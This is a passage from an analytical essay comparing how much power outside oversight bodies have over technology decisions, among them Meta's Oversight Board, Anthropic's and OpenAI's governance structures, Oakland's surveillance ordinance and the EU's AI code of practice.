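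Turner reports one measured effect on users. Governments sometimes ask Meta to remove posts they say break local law. On the Board's advice, Meta began telling users more specifically why their posts had disappeared. Over a year, the rate at which it notified users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and it approached 100% for content Meta restricted under local laws.

This changed what the company does, which is more than most sponsors of public forums have documented. The size of the change is unclear because Meta's summary doesn't give the starting rates. If Facebook had notified 60% of these users before, a rise of 9% could mean a new rate of about 65% or 69%. The figures also don't show what people did with the information. A journalist who learns that a government had her article removed can challenge the decision in court, so researchers could count how many users did so before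 and after the change.

### What the Board couldn't prevent

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. It replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts. The Oversight Board had ruled on such matters for four years, but nothing obliged Meta to consult it first. Three months later the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and urged it to assess their effects on human rights.

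Meta later asked the Board how to expand Community Notes to other countries, which Turner lists among the highlights of the Board's work in late 2025. Meta framed the question as though the expansion would go ahead. In March 2026 the Board warned that the plan posed risks to human rights, but Meta did not have to follow its advice. Meta can therefore bypass the Board on the largest questions by changing its policies, and the Board will then judge individual posts partly by the new rules.

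*AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by a founding member of the Board, acknowledges several other weaknesses in the Board. Meta chose many of the first members. The Board now recruits its own, but still has too many lawyers and too few people from outside North America and Europe. The article suggests adding young people, ordinary users and AI annotators.

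The Board's funding is another weakness because Meta is the trust's only contributor. Carozza, the Board's co-chair, writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that the company has committed enough for the Board to operate through 2028. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to add more. Members therefore have considerable freedom in any one case, but less as 2028 approaches, because a dispute with Meta could then affect whether the Board continues. The founding member proposes a fund paid for by the whole industry.

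### Should AI companies copy the Board?

Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Board, argue that AI companies should set up similar bodies before a disaster forces them to. They think laws are necessary but too slow to keep up with each generation of technology. A credible body needs three things, in their view:

- Overseers who are independent of the company and come from many parts of the world. They should have irrevocable funding and fixed terms, and the company should be able to remove them only for good cause.
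- Standards that the company can't change whenever it likes, such as human rights law or a charter.
- Published decisions with reasons, and a public reply from the company to each one.

They add that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has no means of enforcement, citing their fellow Board member Suzanne Nossel, who has also criticised it for not recognising users' rights. If Claude breaks a rule in the constitution, the user has no independent body to complain to.

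The proposal deserves serious consideration, though it comes from people who help run the institution they recommend. It is less clear what an AI board's binding rulings would cover. Suppose the invented city's chatbot tells a claimant that she can't appeal, and a board rules that the answer was wrong. Meta can obey a ruling by removing a post, but removing one answer wouldn't stop the chatbot from repeating the mistake, because the model writes a new answer every time. The developer would have to change the rulebook, the training or a filter, and Meta's Board can only recommend changes of that kind.

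An AI company that copied Meta's division of powers would therefore have to follow its board's rulings on individual answers, where rulings achieve the least. It would do more for users by giving the board binding power over a few larger decisions, such as whether to launch a feature for children or suspend one after a pattern of harm.

Those decisions also require more knowledge. In Frazier and colleagues' podcast, the host contrasts a post that calls for people's deaths, which is easy to judge, with a company's decision to release an AI agent that could replace 10,000 jobs within days. Few boards have the expertise, time and staff to judge decisions like the second. More varied membership might help with complex problems, though research on working teams suggests that the average benefit is very small.

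More broadly, critics of company boards worry that a private body may give a company's power a legitimacy it hasn't earned. Klonick reports that senior people at Meta who once tried to kill the Board have come to like it, partly because it does difficult thinking for them. Supporters can fairly take this as a sign that the Board is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the Board restrains Meta, since executives might also come to like a board that rarely constrains them much.

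Other companies have had little reason to follow Meta's example. The Board's creators hoped it would serve as a model, and Klonick says TikTok and people at YouTube considered setting up something similar. They decided against it because their reputations weren't suffering as badly as Meta's. A board can bind only companies that have agreed to obey it, though Turner describes the Board as "increasingly positioned" to help the whole technology sector. Yoshino expects AI companies to act only after a crisis larger than the reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm.

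### Anthropic's Trust and the flotation

Anthropic gave an outside body power over who runs the company instead of over particular decisions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

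To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to work through those directors. All four would have to vote against the release, because if one sided with the other three, they would lose 4–3. They would then have to either replace the chief executive or instruct him to stop the release. The trustees could remove a dissenting director and appoint another, but the model might be on sale by then.

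It isn't clear whether the directors would vote. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for managers to leave such decisions to the board. He calls the arrangement a gamble on the character of five people. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have protected the company's mission or made the trustees less independent.

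In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos praised the Trust as innovative but criticised its secrecy. The agreement that governs it wasn't public, trustees served terms of only one year, and shareholders could override them using powers that few people understood. With such short terms, a trustee who angers the company may be gone before the dispute is resolved.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. The Trust kept its power to choose four of the seven directors. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, which is enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

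The founders' majority protects Anthropic from investors who want to put profit first, but it also prevents outside shareholders who want more caution from electing a director without the founders' support. When Anthropic created the Trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. If the founders' shares carry the same weight in that vote as in director elections, other shareholders can't reach a supermajority without them. The flotation therefore left the balance between the Trust and the founders as the main check on the company.

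It also made the financial cost of caution more visible. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 10%, shareholders would lose about $130 billion on paper. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against its mission and the interests of people it affects. This gives its directors a legal reason to accept such a loss, but the law doesn't specify when they should.

An earlier decision gives some idea of how the structure works under commercial pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic largely dropped its promise not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards. Just Security quotes Anthropic's chief scientist as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company's earlier safety policy required directors to approve changes in consultation with the Trust. The trustees may have agreed, since a company that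 falls behind has less influence over how others build AI. Without published minutes, outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed, objected or had little say.

### OpenAI's power to halt a release

A board's legal powers may be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors exercised their right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom they accused of not being consistently candid with them. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later found that the directors had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. A board that wanted to stop a release on safety grounds could still face the same opposition.

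OpenAI has since strengthened its formal safeguards. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. According to Stokel-Walker, this authority comes from an agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The agreement makes the committee's authority more secure than a company policy would, because OpenAI would have to answer to a public official if it ignored the committee.

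In the everyday process, OpenAI's management still decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Staff assess its risks and recommend safeguards, and then Altman or somebody he designates makes the decision. The committee has to step in to change the outcome, so if its members are unsure or slow, the release goes ahead. The committee would have more influence if no major model could go on sale without its written approval. Stanford's ethics panel has that kind of influence over researchers because they receive no money until it finishes its review.

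Another problem is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". To reduce this conflict, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, may observe the commercial board but not vote on it.

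OpenAI's other outside experts have less power. The company created its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 to advise on how chatbots affect people's mental health, and stated that it would remain responsible for its own decisions. The council may know more about vulnerable users than the committee does, but it cannot halt a release as the committee can. OpenAI could require the committee to answer the council's objections before a relevant feature launches.

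### Has any body stopped a release?

Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee's proceedings were confidential, and declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. The founding member of Meta's Board complains in Just Security that the committee didn't stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite warnings from former employees and others. This doesn't prove that the committee failed, because its members may have examined the features and found the safeguards sufficient, or required changes that nobody announced.

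Schuett and colleagues mention that an internal review committee at Google DeepMind played a key part in deciding how to release AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Because the committee was internal, it isn't an example of outside power. Companies have also held models back on their own initiative. In 2019 OpenAI released a small version of its language model GPT-2 first, then released larger ones after watching for misuse.

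The best-documented changes to AI products after an outside body intervened therefore come from Axon and Meta. Axon held back face recognition after advice and paused its drone after the resignations, and Meta labelled more manipulated media. The outsiders had no power to compel any of these three changes, but they could speak in public, which may be worth more than a formal veto whose use nobody outside the company can see.

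A veto can still work in private if managers fix problems because they expect the committee to object. To let outsiders check, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish a short record a year after each major release. It would cover what the overseers reviewed, whether they asked for changes and whether the company made them. The delay would protect most commercial secrets, and the companies could leave out details that could help somebody misuse a model.

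### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and strong internal controls. The accord also deals with oversight by boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

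All of it is voluntary. Tom Wheeler objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies may define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Even an independent audit can miss the main danger if the company chooses the questions. For example, an auditor could confirm that the invented city's software vendor followed its own testing procedure, even though that procedure never measured how many honest claims the fraud score delays.

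The accord does give critics a public promise to cite when a company falls short. Critics could also cite Macron's promise to France's climate convention, but his government still weakened many of the convention's proposals.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the signatories are also planning a body to set common standards. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the most advanced AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The industry funds FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create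 an AI standards body*, 2026).

The companies first wanted federal supervision for the standards authority too. That plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that they now plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The plans don't yet specify how it would enforce any of this.

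Leaving the government out removes much of what makes FINRA effective. FINRA can fine firms, which can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission. US law also generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm it expels loses its business. A company expelled by the AI authority could keep selling its models. If following a testing rule cost a company $50 million in delays and leaving the authority cost it $10 million in bad publicity, leaving would be cheaper unless customers or governments added a large enough penalty.

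Graham Steele argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (2026) that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Gadinis is more worried about a regulator controlled by the White House and prefers independent standards and audits. Both concerns are reasonable, because a government could use a regulator to punish companies it dislikes, and companies that write their own rules may write easy ones. FINRA, an industry body overseen by a government agency, is meant to address both.

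FINRA also offers a precedent for outside members, since its rules require more "public" governors than industry ones on its board. "Public" governors are people with no significant business ties to the firms, who could be retired officials or investors who lost their savings to a dishonest broker. The AI authority could go further and reserve some seats for organisations that represent affected people, such as patients' groups or trade unions. Those members would need access to test results and enough votes to block a weak standard. Otherwise, they would be in the same position as the two claimants on the city's nine-member committee.

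Even without legal backing, the authority could gain some power over companies through its certificates. If hospitals, banks and government departments refused to buy any model that a certified auditor hadn't tested, a company that left the authority would lose sales. The invented city could do this on its own by writing the requirement into its contract for the benefits chatbot. The contract could also give claimants the right to see the auditor's findings.

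## What have public bodies with outside members achieved?

A government can write an outside body's powers into law, which makes them harder to withdraw than a company's promise. Even so, most public bodies that review AI only advise. They differ more in what officials must show them and whether they see it before or after officials decide.

### How Oakland reviews surveillance technology

The Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California, is one of the strongest local examples. It grew out of a dispute over the Domain Awareness Center, a hub for combining camera feeds and other data. CityLab (2019) reports that emails revealed the hub's real purpose was to spy on protesters, and that the city then scaled it back. A temporary committee that wrote rules for the hub recommended a permanent body because the technology would keep changing. *Creation of a Privacy Advisory Commission* (DeVries,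 2015) proposed to the city that the mayor appoint nine members, subject to the city council's approval.

The commission's first big job was to draft the law it now works under. Members wrote it with city staff and discussed it at six monthly meetings and a public hearing, according to the City of Oakland (2017). The city attorney then rearranged the text without changing its substance, and the council adopted a surveillance ordinance in May 2018. This was an unusually large role for outsiders, because in most consultations they only comment on a draft that officials have written.

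Oakland's law covers technology that can track individuals, including licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that forecasts crime. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the current steps.

1. Before applying for money or inviting bids, city staff notify the commission's chair, who puts the plan on the next agenda.
2. Staff give the commission an impact report and a proposed policy for using the technology. The report has to cover costs, possible bias, the alternatives, and what happened in other places that tried it.
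3. The commission recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it takes more than 90 days, staff can go to the council without its advice.
4. The council considers the advice and decides at a public meeting. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the plan protects civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
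5. Every year, staff report how they used the technology, who received the data and whether it worked. The council then decides whether the city may go on using it.

The commission can delay a purchase but not block it. Residents have more power, because anyone can sue the city for breaking the ordinance or a use policy. A person whose data the city misused can recover at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. A 60-day violation would cost the city at least $6,000 per successful claimant, plus legal fees.

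Oakland had banned its own use of face recognition. The commission and city staff met several times to revise the ordinance, and in 2021 the council extended the ban to other ways of identifying people at a distance, such as by their walk, and to predictive policing. The ordinance defines predictive policing as using existing data to forecast where crime will happen or who is likely to be connected to it. The council had police software in mind, but the invented city's fraud score might fit this definition, since benefit fraud is a crime.

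### Oakland's dispute over Flock cameras

The commission has done best when police and council members were willing to negotiate with it. An earlier dispute over plate readers, which photograph passing cars and store the records for police to search, ended in a compromise. In the City of Oakland's *Sheng Thao works with Chief, Privacy Commission, and Council*, the police chief at the time said the agreement would let his department do its job while protecting privacy.

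In 2024 the California Highway Patrol hired Flock Safety to install 480 license plate readers in and around Oakland, and the city's police gained access to the data. Police then proposed their own two-year, $2.25 million contract. It would keep about 290 readers, add 40 cameras with live video, and let owners of private cameras connect them to the system. Opponents feared that federal agents would use the records to find immigrants.

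In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against the plan, according to the Bay Area news service Local News Matters. Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company* reports that two commissioners resigned the following month. One of them, the former chair Brian Hofer, sued the city, alleging that police had not followed their own rules against sharing the data with agencies outside California. The next day a council committee split 2–2 after more than 100 people had signed up to speak, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The tie should have delayed the plan, but another committee sent it to the full council, which approved it 7–1 in December.

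The council did add safeguards against sharing data outside the state and required five independent audits over the two years. These addressed one of the main privacy concerns, so the commission may have helped bring them about. But hundreds of residents and several campaign groups were raising the same concern, which was also at issue in a lawsuit, and two council members proposed the amendments. The audits could matter, since Mountain View, another Bay Area city, ended its own Flock contract after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to access its data without the police department's knowledge.

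By August 2026 Oakland still hadn't signed the contract, so the new cameras hadn't arrived. In Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter who follows the council says nobody seems to know why. One theory is that the city is waiting to see how the litigation goes. Police were probably still using the existing readers through their agreement with the Highway Patrol. Opponents got some of what they wanted, but there is no good evidence that the commission's vote was the reason.

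The ordinance's clearest achievement is letting residents see what the system does. The annual report for 2025 disclosed that the system made about 638 million records of passing cars, or 1.75 million a day, and that dozens of other agencies could search them. Police told the council in December that the cameras had led to 98 arrests since July 2024. Even if all 98 had happened in 2025, that would be one arrest for every 6.5 million records. Police also credit the cameras with deterring robberies and killings, which arrest counts don't measure, but they offered no comparison with similar cities that lack cameras. Without the ordinance, the council would have weighed those claims without knowing how many records the system made.

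The commission survived the resignations. Minutes of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) show five members of the nine-seat body voting in June. The commission's work is mostly routine. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for that meeting included the revised plate-reader policy, heat-sensing cameras on police helicopters, and a report on video transmitters that police hadn't used in 2025.

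### Surveillance laws in other American cities

Oakland's ordinance is one of the laws that campaigners call Community Control Over Police Surveillance. Most of these laws require an impact report and a use policy, and almost all require elected officials to approve a purchase, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. *New CCOPS on the Beat*, by the campaign group S.T.O.P., counted 15 places that had passed such a law by February 2020. A review on Lawfare found the laws promising but warned that vendors could still use non-disclosure agreements to hide their products from scrutiny. Oakland's ordinance addresses this by voiding any contract term that conflicts with it.

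San Diego has gone further than Oakland in removing cameras, mostly because of pressure from people with no official role. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras, which its sustainability department presented as a way to study traffic and parking. Police started using the footage in 2018, residents protested, and the city switched the cameras off in 2020. It later bought 500 new cameras with Flock's plate readers, although its privacy board had advised against them in 2023. On 16 November 2026 the council voted 7–0 to end the programme. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), which reprints a local newspaper's history, credits a coalition of civil rights groups, immigrant groups and technology experts that formed during the first dispute. PANA belongs to that coalition, but the newspaper's account also describes a national backlash against Flock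 and fear of the Trump administration's immigration raids.

San Diego's council heard expert objections in 2023 and overruled them. The change by 2026 seems to have been political. A board can put arguments and facts on record for campaigners to use later, but it can't itself put electoral pressure on council members.

Elected officials and voters can also loosen these laws. San Francisco banned police face recognition in 2019, but in 2024 its voters approved a measure that lets police try some new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) places the change in a history of police intelligence-gathering since the attacks of September 2001. Other Bay Area cities are dropping or restricting Flock, but many San Francisco officials still support it, according to KQED's *As Bay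 Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026). KQED reports that the city has to reconsider its Flock contract in February 2027.

Berkeley's council considered a Flock contract in March 2026 and put off a decision. The vice-chair of the city's Police Accountability Board then drafted a memo about the purchase, *Proposed Memorandum to City Council re “Surveillance Technology Procurement* (Wilson, 2026), which objects to a deficient process and dependence on one vendor, and points to competing products. Such an objection is useful because a council that wants plate readers can act on it without giving them up.

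### The West Midlands ethics committee

In England, West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up an ethics committee in 2019 to review the force's data science projects. Its outside members include lawyers and data scientists. They can advise the force to go ahead, make changes, supply more information or stop, but the chief constable makes the decision. The committee publishes its minutes.

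The committee's best-known case is Most Serious Violence, a model funded by the Home Office to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within the next two years. In 2020 its developers found a coding error in the training data. After they corrected it, the model's accuracy fell from as much as 75% to below 20%. The committee unanimously advised against developing the model further in that form, and police never used it.

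A model that was wrong more than 80% of the time would probably have failed even without a committee, but the public was able to find out from the committee's papers. Police forces rarely announce the failure of a prediction system they haven't yet used. Because this failure was made public, other forces can learn from it.

The number of projects a committee rejects is a poor measure of its influence. A project may come back several times with changes, and developers may drop a bad idea because they expect the committee to object. Researchers would need to compare the version of each project that members first saw with the one officers eventually used. Marion Oswald, a law professor and the committee's first chair, has led much of the published research on it, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing. Oswald herself argues that ethical review isn't enough without clear law and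 scientific standards.

The committee also depends on a police and crime commissioner, and in November 2025 the British government announced that it would abolish those posts in 2028. Whoever takes over the commissioner's duties could keep the committee, but may not want to.

### New York's task force without a list

New York City's task force on automated decisions was an outside body with no right to information. In 2017 council member James Vacca proposed making city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they use to make decisions about people. Agencies and companies objected, and the law that passed in 2018 created the task force to study the subject instead. Its members included city officials, academics and advocates. They were supposed to recommend how the city should explain automated decisions, check them for bias and help people harmed by them.

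The law didn't require agencies to share information that was proprietary or whose release might interfere with policing. Members asked which systems the city used but never got a full list. In April 2019 two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the city council that they couldn't make useful recommendations without concrete examples. It is hard to say how an agency should explain a decision without knowing whether it comes from a simple points score or a neural network.

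The task force's report in November 2019 consisted largely of general principles. Some outside experts thought poorly of the process, so the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published a "shadow report" with more specific proposals. The mayor created a post to oversee the city's algorithms, and a 2022 law required agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use. The task force's public failure may have contributed to that law. But if the city had passed the reporting requirement first, the task force would have had the agencies' reports to study.

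If the invented city set up a similar panel, it might let the fraud score's vendor withhold the inputs as a trade secret. Claimants on the panel could still describe losing their payments, but they couldn't find out that moving house had raised their scores. They could then only recommend "transparency", which the city could accept without changing anything.

### A thousand people and the EU's code of practice

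The European Union tried participation on a larger scale when it wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that make these models, and the code describes how to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties either way, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

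The nearly 1,000 participants came from AI companies, universities, civil society and groups representing copyright holders. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Participants saw every draft but had no vote on it. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and released the final code in July 2025.

The provision on which risks companies must assess was weakened, then partly restored. The first draft's list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination, alongside cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and loss of control over a model. The third draft moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a second list, which companies only had to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act and said the code was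 rewriting it. The final version requires companies to assess four named risks (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and to follow a process for identifying others, including risks to fundamental rights.

Critics therefore recovered part of what they had lost. The timing suggests that their protests helped, though the members of parliament had political weight that ordinary participants lacked. The drafts did not link changes to specific comments, so outsiders can't tell who persuaded the chairs to weaken the provision. A ledger like the one Mushkani proposes would have been especially useful here, since everyone could read the text before and after the changes.

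Not all participants had the same access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while many others could do little more in meetings than vote for one another's questions online. The workshops had a practical purpose, because only the providers knew whether a proposed test was feasible. But this also makes such meetings risky, because nobody else in the room can check a company's claim that a rule is impossible. Reporters Without Borders left the process in March 2025, saying that the industry had too much influence and that the draft did little to protect reliable information.

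Companies complained as well. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the whole code. Each side has a reason to complain whatever the text contains, so complaints from both don't prove that the chairs found a fair balance. The signatures are better evidence that companies found the code acceptable than that it serves the public.

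The AI Act also creates a permanent advisory forum. The Commission chooses members from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, while the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three standards bodies have permanent seats. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, but its opinions are not binding. The Commission invited applications in 2025, too late for the forum to help write the code.

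### Who sits on Canada's AI council

In Canada the argument is about who sits on the National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which Prime Minister Mark Carney set up on 2 October 2026 to advise on the country's AI strategy. *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists twelve members and one more who sits because of another post. They include Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who led one of the EU code's working groups, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

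AI by All's open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, points out that none of the council's members clearly represents a civil society or community organisation. The government also did not identify seats for Indigenous peoples, trade unions, disabled people or young people. The government's announcement says that understanding AI takes an increasingly wide range of expertise and experience, and the signatories use this reasoning to argue for seats for these groups. They ask for a separate process between governments for First Nations, Inuit and Métis, because these peoples have constitutional rights and aren't simply another interest group. They also complain that a 30-day consultation on the strategy in 2025 was inadequate.

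Knowing how a benefits office treats a claimant who can't use its website is relevant to the council's work, because its subjects include public services and jobs. That differs from general knowledge of AI's risks to the public, which people such as Bengio and Hadfield have studied for years and which the government could cite as its reason for choosing members like them.

New members would bring new information but have little power, because the council only advises and ministers remain responsible for decisions. Its support team works in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister. Karadeglija (2026), in *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*, reports that Carney will also help set the agenda. His involvement may make ministers take the advice more seriously, but it is hard to reconcile with the government's claim that the advice is independent. If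 he would rather not discuss how an immigration algorithm treats refugees, an advocate on the council could struggle to raise it. The letter's signatories might gain more from a right to add items to the agenda and from a public reply to each recommendation, which Meta must already give its Oversight Board.

In November 2026 the government named a separate council on AI and culture, which Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) describes as helping officials and the creative sector deal with rapid change. Refugees and welfare claimants have no equivalent body, though they have more to lose from a government algorithm than most film-makers.

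### What influential bodies have in common

| Body | What it may see | When it reviews | What officials owe it | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland's commission | Impact reports, use policies and annual reports, by law | Before bids, before approval and every year | The council must consider its advice and justify approval | Helped write the ordinance and widen its bans |
| West Midlands committee | What the police submit | During development | Chief constable considers its advice | Advised against a violence model that had already failed |
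| New York's task force | What agencies chose to share | Mostly after systems were in use | Nothing binding | General report; a reporting law came later |
| EU code's working groups | Every draft | Before enforcement began | Chairs considered comments | Risks to fundamental rights partly restored |
| Canada's council | No right of access announced | As the strategy develops | No duty to reply announced | Too new to judge |

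The evidence is strongest for giving these bodies a legal right to information. This right let Oakland's commissioners discuss real systems and costs, which New York's task force could not do despite having several well-qualified members. It also helped people outside the commission, since the annual reports are public. A committee that depends on what officials choose to submit, like the one in the West Midlands, can still do useful work if those officials cooperate.

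Early review probably helps too. Plans are easier to change before a city has bought anything, and officials can accept an objection without admitting to a mistake. But Oakland's council saw the commission's objection to the Flock contract in time and approved the contract anyway. Amsterdam's welfare council objected to Smart Check before the city tested it, and the city went ahead with the test. Early advice seems to work best on details, such as how long police keep data, and much less well when outsiders oppose the whole system.

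Advice is harder to ignore quietly when it is published. Publication allowed journalists to report the failure of the violence model, and Oakland's residents to cite the commission's 4–2 vote when criticizing the council. A duty to reply should make advice even harder to ignore, but none of the five bodies has a strict one. Oakland comes closest, because its council has to find that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the council can make that finding in one sentence, without answering each of the commission's objections.

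There is even less evidence about paid staff. The officials who support these bodies generally work for the governments under review, so the cases can't show what independent staff would achieve. Volunteers who meet once a month are unlikely to check 638 million plate records, but an analyst working for the commission could at least examine a sample for searches that broke the rules.

Five bodies are far too few to show which of these five conditions matter, because the conditions can each be present or absent, which gives 32 possible combinations. The bodies also work on different subjects under different laws, and one of them is two months old. Oakland may have a strong ordinance and an attentive council because its residents already cared about surveillance. If so, copying the ordinance elsewhere would achieve less.

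The American surveillance laws offer the best chance of a larger test. Some cities with these laws also have an outside commission, while others leave the review to elected officials. Researchers could compare the first version of each police proposal in these cities with the version the council approved, and count the limits on data sharing, storage and use that officials added. They should also compare each city before and after it set up a commission.
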